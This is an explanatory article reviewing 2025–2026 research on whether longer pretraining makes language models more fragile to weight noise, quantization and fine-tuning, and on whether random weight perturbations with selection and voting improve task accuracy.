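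## Does longer training make a network more fragile?

Longer pretraining usually makes a language model more fragile, meaning that the same random change to its weights does more damage. But most training runs also lower the learning rate as they go, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this causes much of the fragility. Researchers still disagree about how much the additional text contributes by itself.

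### The same noise after more training

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues trained language models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell to zero along a cosine curve in every run, so even the shortest run produced a finished model rather than a snapshot from a longer run.

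They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured perplexity on web text the models had not seen. They scaled the noise in each layer by the spread of that layer's initial weights and by a factor γ. Layers with larger initial weights received more noise, but the amount didn't depend on how long the model had trained.

For a given γ, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Perplexity probably understates the effect, because a given rise in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor and so adds fewer points when perplexity is already low.

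The perplexity of the noisy model can follow a U-shaped curve, because longer training both improves the model and makes the noise more harmful. The numbers below are invented. The larger noise is twice the size and does four times the damage, as the second-order expansion predicts for small changes.

| Training tokens (billions) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity without noise | 40.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
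| Damage from smaller noise | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity with smaller noise | 40.5 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 27.8 |
| Damage from larger noise | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Perplexity with larger noise | 42.0 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 36.2 |

Between 32 and 64 billion tokens, the model without noise improves by 1.5 points, but the damage from the larger noise grows by 2.4 points, so the noisy model gets worse. With the smaller noise, the model is still improving at 128 billion tokens. The turning point also came earlier with larger noise in the real experiments.

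### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and film reviews. They used the learning rate to control how far the weights moved, since that distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the length of pretraining. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer.

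In practice, engineers choose the learning rate that works best for the new task. A lower rate protects a fragile model but may keep it from learning the task well. For four of the six tasks in the main comparison, longer pretraining eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's perplexity on web text, even with the best rate for each task. For two of the six, it eventually worsened performance on the task itself.

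The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, whose developers released checkpoints from the whole run. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on conversations, the later checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and 2% lower on the ARC science questions. On general benchmarks, it scored about the same as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

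OLMo-1B is weaker evidence than the small models. All its checkpoints come from a single run, and the later ones also had a lower learning rate, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Each new feature adds a way to do damage

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and is trained to reproduce a fixed matrix A. A consists of d features, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with strength σ. If the initial weights are very small, the network learns the features one at a time, starting with the strongest.

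Learning feature n removes an error of σₙ² from the loss. To represent the feature, each of the two matrices has to contain a component of size √σₙ, which then amplifies any noise in the other matrix. If the noise in every weight has variance γ², this adds dγ²σₙ to the average loss for each matrix. The net effect of learning the feature on the noisy network's loss is

σₙ(2dγ² − σₙ).

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the noisy loss by 15, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. The network learns weak features last, so further training eventually raises the noisy loss. This is consistent with the trace formula, in which each new feature adds 4dσₙ to the trace of the Hessian.

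Fine-tuning works similarly in this model. Suppose it changes a feature's strength from σ to σ′. If the network had already learned the feature, its error on the original task is now (σ′ − σ)². If it hadn't, the feature stays at zero and the error is σ². Having learned the feature therefore increases the error when σ′ is more than twice σ. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can delay the harm, but the network then learns the new task less well.

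The proof assumes a network without nonlinear activation functions, unlimited Gaussian input data, initial weights near zero and noise that is large enough compared with the weakest feature. For fine-tuning, it also assumes that the new task uses the same features with different strengths. Pretraining in the model takes infinitely small steps, so the learning rate plays no role. The proof shows that additional learning alone can make a network fragile, but not that this is the main cause of fragility in real language models.

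### Quantization as a test

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, for example, a weight can take only 16 values, multiplied by a scale factor that it shares with neighboring weights. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, so the rise in loss is another measure of fragility. Because the rounding error scales with the weights, this test is less sensitive than fixed-size noise to changes in their overall scale.

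Two early studies found that more training data makes the damage from quantization worse. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports this for every model size it tested. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) finds that the damage to Pythia checkpoints is roughly proportional to D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the data would increase the damage by about 45%.

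Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that these studies confused the effect of data with that of the learning rate. One of their examples is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. Quantization damage rose early in training, stayed fairly level for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate began to fall.

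Even if quantization damage stays level while the learning rate is constant, that doesn't rule out an effect of training length, because lowering the rate later could still do more harm than lowering it earlier. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this by training a model with 160 million weights at a constant rate and lowering the rate after different amounts of data. This produced finished models trained on roughly 10 to 100 billion tokens. Quantizing them to 4 bits did similar damage to all of them.

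They also repeated the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Precision* with two learning-rate schedules. With a cosine schedule, the damage grew with the amount of data, as it had in the original. When they held the learning rate constant and lowered it only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

Instead of lowering the learning rate to finish training, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept it constant and averaged the weights of recent checkpoints, which also reduces noise. The averaged model was worse at full precision than models trained with a falling rate, but better than all of them after 3-bit quantization.

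### Curvature during language-model training

A falling learning rate could cause fragility by raising the limit on curvature. Kalra and colleagues tracked curvature in language models with a measure they call critical sharpness,

λ_c = 2/η_c,

where η_c is the lowest learning rate at which the next training step would increase the loss. To find it, they double or halve a trial rate until they have one value that raises the loss and one that doesn't, then narrow the gap. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no calculation of the Hessian.

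They found that critical sharpness in OLMo-2 dropped early, then kept rising through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 50 billion of more specialized training. The learning rate was falling for almost all of that time, so this run can't separate the two explanations. Their smaller models are more informative, because critical sharpness stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant.

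Critical sharpness describes the direction of the next training step, but the average damage from small random changes depends on the trace of the Hessian. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated this trace for their model with 160 million weights. It was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much like the quantization damage. The largest eigenvalue also rose for a while early in the constant phase, but the other eigenvalues stayed small until the rate fell.

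Forgetting after fine-tuning follows the same timing. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports that this forgetting increased suddenly in SmolLM3 at the point in pretraining where the learning rate began to fall. The paper calls this evidence correlational because it comes from runs that other groups had already completed.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights, comparing a constant learning rate with six schedules that lowered it. The constant rate gave a pretraining loss 0.07 higher than the best of the six for the smaller model and 0.13 higher for the larger. But after fine-tuning, its average benchmark score was 0.3 points higher than the best of the six for the smaller model and 1.1 points higher for the larger. In a longer run of the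 smaller model, on 2 trillion tokens, the advantage was 0.7 points.

These gains are small, and scores after fine-tuning don't directly measure fragility. But Yano and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate left the smaller model with two to three times the Hessian trace. Across the schedules, models with a higher trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71).

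### Whether length still matters

Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, so a difference in final rate can't explain the original result for small models. But a cosine schedule keeps the rate below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of any run, which is about 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. The curvature therefore has more time to rise at low rates in a longer run, and this design can't separate that from the effect of training on more text.

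A partly overlapping team has since replicated the result. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens. Longer training with the standard recipe made the models more sensitive to noise, 4-bit quantization and fine-tuning.

Watts and colleagues also trained a 60-million-weight model with a learning rate that stayed constant until the last 10% of the run, then fell. The model was still most sensitive to quantization when it had trained on the most data, which seems to conflict with the 160-million-weight result. One possible reason is that they trained for much longer relative to the model's size, up to 3,200 tokens per weight compared with about 600. Another is that the last 10% of a longer run contains more tokens, so the learning rate fell over a longer period.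 A better test would lower the rate over the same number of tokens in every run and vary only the amount of training before that.

Their other experiments also suggest that the learning rate matters. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of the run produced the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting. A peak rate ten times the best one for pretraining led to the least quantization damage.

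Long training evidently doesn't have to leave a model this fragile. Watts and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that favors flatter regions by computing each step's gradient a short way uphill from the current weights. For a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code then raised the loss on web text by 0.1 instead of 0.5. When they used the method for just the final 50 billion tokens of training OLMo-2-1B, forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics fell by 31%, and the damage from 4-bit quantization fell by 40%. The method did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music-related text.

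Curvature at the trained weights doesn't fully account for the damage. Springer and colleagues found that the second-order expansion was accurate for very small changes but greatly underestimated the damage from larger noise and from fine-tuning on news articles. Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the damage from fine-tuning on code. It's unclear why these results disagree, though the two studies used different models and fine-tuning data.

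Other training choices also affect how well a network fine-tunes. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning, sometimes even when it made the base model worse. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeats the OLMo-1B experiment and reports less harm from long pretraining when the training objective changes gradually at the start of fine-tuning, or when fine-tuning includes some of the old data.

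### Longer training and larger models

Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models tolerate more noise, although larger models are often trained for longer. This doesn't contradict progressive sensitivity, because their comparison varied model size, while Springer and colleagues varied the length of training at a fixed size. *Scaling Laws for Precision* finds both effects. Quantization damage grows with the amount of training data at every model size, but it is smaller in larger models trained on the same amount of data.

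Both effects would follow if fragility depended on the number of training tokens per weight. This could also explain why the 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no decline. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per weight for OLMo-1B but about 430 for the larger model. OLMo-1B's decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, and the larger model would need roughly 17 trillion to reach the same ratio. But the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because SmolLM3's quantization damage stayed fairly level up to about 3,300 tokens per weight and jumped only when its learning rate fell.

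## Can random changes near the trained weights improve a model?

Random changes to the weights can improve a large pretrained language model on a particular task. The best single change usually helps only a little on new questions, but a vote among a few dozen changed models can help a lot. Researchers agree that these gains occur but disagree about their cause. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that large models have many task experts close to their trained weights, but Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, get similar gains without changing any weights.

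### How many changes help

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change δ raises a model's score s on a task by at least a margin m:

P[s(θ + δ) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Researchers added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of changes that matched or beat the original score rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The share of changes that gained at least 5% also grew with model size.

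The 64% is less remarkable than it looks, because a change that only altered which questions the model got right would match or beat the original score about half the time. Much of the rise may therefore come from larger models tolerating noise better, so that more changes have little effect on the score. The gains of 5% or more are harder to explain this way.

### Why one task can improve while the pretraining loss barely moves

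Pretraining lowers the average loss over many kinds of text, and the weights that are best for the average needn't be best for any one kind. Suppose a model with a single weight w has two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0. Moving w to 0.1 raises the average by only 0.01, but lowers the first task's loss by 0.19 and raises the second's by 0.21.

In a real model, a task's own loss can have a slope g at the trained weights even if the average loss has almost none. A random change then adds g·δ, which can be positive or negative and is typically about σ‖g‖ in size, to the average curvature damage of ½σ² tr(H), where H is now the Hessian of that task's loss. The share of changes that lower the task's loss is therefore roughly

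Φ(−σ tr(H) / (2‖g‖)),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below x. With σ = 0.001 and a slope of length 2, a trace of 10,000 makes fewer than 1% of changes helpful, while a trace of 1,000 makes about 40% helpful. A model that tolerates noise better can thus have far more helpful neighbors, even if its slope for the task is no steeper.

Useful directions also don't have to be very precise. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting the weights together along a small number of directions could work as well as fine-tuning them all separately.

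### Specialists and simple signals

Gan and Isola also asked whether the helpful changes improve models in general or only on particular tasks. They ranked 500 changes on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. Their measure of diversity, 1 minus the average correlation, rose with model size. They also report that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others.

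Low correlation between the rankings is weaker evidence of specialization than a consistent trade-off would be, because rankings dominated by chance are also uncorrelated. In a small model, a damaging change can lower every score, which makes the rankings agree. Diversity may rise with model size partly because larger models sustain less of this shared damage.

In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue one-dimensional signals, then made 1,000 random changes to the weights and tested how well each changed network continued a straight line. Without pretraining, none of the changes produced a good continuation. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, different changes produced different continuations, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and random changes didn't improve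 it. Variety in the pretraining data therefore seems to affect whether random changes help, at least in this setting, but Gan and Isola leave open whether it explains the effect in language models.

### Guess, select and vote

RandOpt makes N copies of the trained model, each with a different random change to its weights. N is 5,000 in the main experiments. The method scores each copy on the same 200 training questions and keeps the best K, usually 50. For each new question, it runs the K models and takes their most common answer.

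This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. But RandOpt took a vote over 50 answers to each question, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered once. Gan and Isola found that voting improved the standard methods too. Training one model on the 50 models' answers could avoid most of the extra computation. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, that model scored 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 79.8% for the original model.

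Some of the improvement is superficial. For about three fifths of Qwen2.5-3B's newly correct answers on GSM8K, the original model had already found the right number but written it in the wrong format. For the other two fifths, the original number was wrong.

Voting among changed models improves accuracy much more than picking the best single one. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, tested RandOpt with 1,000 changes to Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown. The original model scored 15.5%, the best single changed model scored 18.9%, and a vote among the best 20 scored 50.1%. A correct answer can win the vote even when most of the models miss it, if their wrong answers differ.

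Choosing the single best model gives disappointing results partly because 200 selection questions are too few to identify it. In one run on GSM8K, Cendra and colleagues ranked 200 changed models by their scores on the selection questions. Among the top models, selection scores rose to 88% while test accuracy stayed at about 68%, so the highest selection scores reflected luck with those questions.

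### The same gains from a fixed model

Dufour and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains, then applied it to smaller and smaller parts of the model. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% originally and 90.8% with RandOpt. Changing only one component of the model's first block, such as a single attention matrix, recovered at least 85% of that gain.

They then left all the weights alone. In their setup, the model always writes the token with the highest score. For each voter, they drew one random number per token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score:

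ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ.

Here ℓ is the model's list of scores and εᵢ is the random list for voter i. Each εᵢ stays the same for every word and every question, so one voter might always slightly raise the score of "therefore" and another the score of "so". The researchers can therefore select good voters on 200 questions and use them again on new ones. Ordinary sampling makes new random choices for each answer, so it has no fixed voters to select.

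The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 50 votes. "Ordinary samples" means a vote among answers sampled randomly from the original model. The tasks are to solve olympiad problems (OlympiadBench), write short programs (MBPP), put story sentences in the right order (ROCStories), and identify the type of a chemical reaction (USPTO).

| Task | Original | Weight changes, N = 1,000 | Weight changes, N = 5,000 | Output bias, N = 1,000 | Ordinary samples |
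|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 90.8% (N = 2,000) | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 74.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 46.2% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ROCStories | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 39.4% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

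On MATH-500, the output bias beats weight changes by 6.6 points when both methods use 1,000 candidates. With 5,000 weight-change candidates, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points, or about two of the 300 test questions. Overall, the output bias does about as well as weight changes without changing the model.

A fairer comparison used Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 candidates for each method. The methods did not differ significantly in 22 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven tasks. The output bias was better in three, all on Countdown or GSM8K. Weight changes were better in the other three, by 1.7 and 0.7 points for two Qwen models on ROCStories and by 2.8 points for OLMo on USPTO. All the Qwen models scored 31.9% on USPTO with either method, the score a model would get by always naming the most common reaction type.

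Reports also disagree about how well ordinary sampling performs. Gan and Isola report that a vote among ordinary samples scored 66.8% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whereas Dufour and colleagues got about 92%. Sampling settings probably account for much of this difference. Selection still matters for weaker models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, ordinary samples scored 24.9%, weight changes 33.2% and the output bias 40.4%.

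### Whether the neighborhood holds distinct experts

Both groups accept that large models keep working after these changes, and that selecting among the changed models and having them vote raises scores. It is still unclear whether the selected models have distinct skills or only give different answers for the vote.

Dufour and colleagues support the second view with a first-order argument. For a small weight change σε,

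ℓ_{θ+σε}(x) ≈ ℓ_θ(x) + σJ(x)ε,

where J(x) contains the slope of each token's score with respect to each weight on input x. A small change to the weights therefore acts mainly as a shift in the output scores. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted the new top token in 89.7% of the cases where a weight change altered it. Agreement fell to 75.9% at σ = 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004, and RandOpt uses values up to 0.003.

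This argument explains why an output bias can replace a weight change, but it doesn't rule out experts. Unlike a fixed bias, the shift J(x)ε depends on the input, so it could favor one token in algebra and another in chemistry. Small fine-tuning updates also act through shifts of this kind, and fine-tuning can teach a model something.

Their tests of the selected models are stronger evidence against the expert view. On Countdown, the best single changed version of OLMo gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on test questions. In a smaller test, selected models averaged 69.7% on new questions, barely more than the 69.4% average for unselected models.

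Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) also find in *Modular Norm RandOpt* that the vote matters more than the quality of individual models. They adjusted the amount of noise to the role and sensitivity of each part of the network. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a vote among 25 models changed this way, without any selection, beat a vote among the best 25 of 300 models changed in the ordinary way. Having more high-scoring candidates would explain only a 1.2- to 1.8-fold reduction in the number of candidates needed, but they observed a twelvefold reduction. Most of the gain came from a better spread of correct answers among the voting models.

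The best evidence for useful structure in the weights comes from Zhang, Yang and Kasneci's *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026). They divided the highest-scoring changes for a task into two halves and compared the main directions in which each half varied. These directions overlapped more than chance would predict in all 25 combinations of five models and five tasks, while the average change was reproducible in only 10. This result is compatible with Dufour and colleagues' finding that selected changes were almost perpendicular to one another, because changes in so many dimensions can share a small component and still be nearly perpendicular.

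Zhang and colleagues then combined good changes into one model, checked it on separate questions and searched again around it. Across the 25 combinations, the average score was 41.9% for the original models, 43.5% for the best single change, 50.0% for the combined model and 56.3% for RandOpt's vote. The combined model answers each question once, so voting can't explain its gain. This is evidence that there are useful directions near the trained weights, but not necessarily that a single random guess can find an expert model there.

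Such experts may exist but be rare. In one of ten guided searches on Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B, Cendra and colleagues found a single model that scored 34.5%, more than twice the original model's score. They didn't find that region again in later runs.

### Improvement when every change is harmful

Evolution strategies use random changes differently. At each step, the researcher scores N changed models and moves the original by a weighted average of the changes:

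θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (η/N) Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ.

Zᵢ is the score of change i minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Each step moves the weights toward changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) showed that 30 changes per step are enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that this works even when all 30 changed models are worse than the original. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles with σ = 0.001. At the start, many of the changed models beat the current one. Partway through training almost none did, yet the model kept improving. A model with a high solution density on a task therefore still has easy gains to make on it, much like the signal network pretrained on a mixture of shapes.

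The second-order expansion explains how random changes can provide useful information about the slope even when none of the changed models is an expert. Suppose the current score is 60, curvature lowers the score of every changed model by 7 points, and the slope adds 2 points for one change and subtracts 2 for another. The changed models score 55 and 51, so both are worse than the original, but comparing them shows which direction is uphill. A step one tenth as long in the better direction keeps a tenth of the slope's benefit and only a hundredth of the curvature's penalty, so the score rises to 60.13. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down in this way, the model improved less than with the weighted average.

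Most of the resulting movement is irrelevant to the task. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on Qwen3-4B. Training on Countdown raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 75% with either method, but the weights moved 87 with evolution strategies and only 1 with GRPO. A pure random walk of T steps in d dimensions would cover a distance of about

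η√(dT/N).

With η = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 changes per step, this is also about 87.

The two methods' updates were nearly perpendicular, but accuracy didn't collapse at any of the three points Hoy and colleagues tested on the straight line between the final models. The models may have learned the same skills despite the distance and angle between them, since random movement could hide a small useful component that both share. That movement does seem to do harm as it accumulates. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolution-strategies model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3%.
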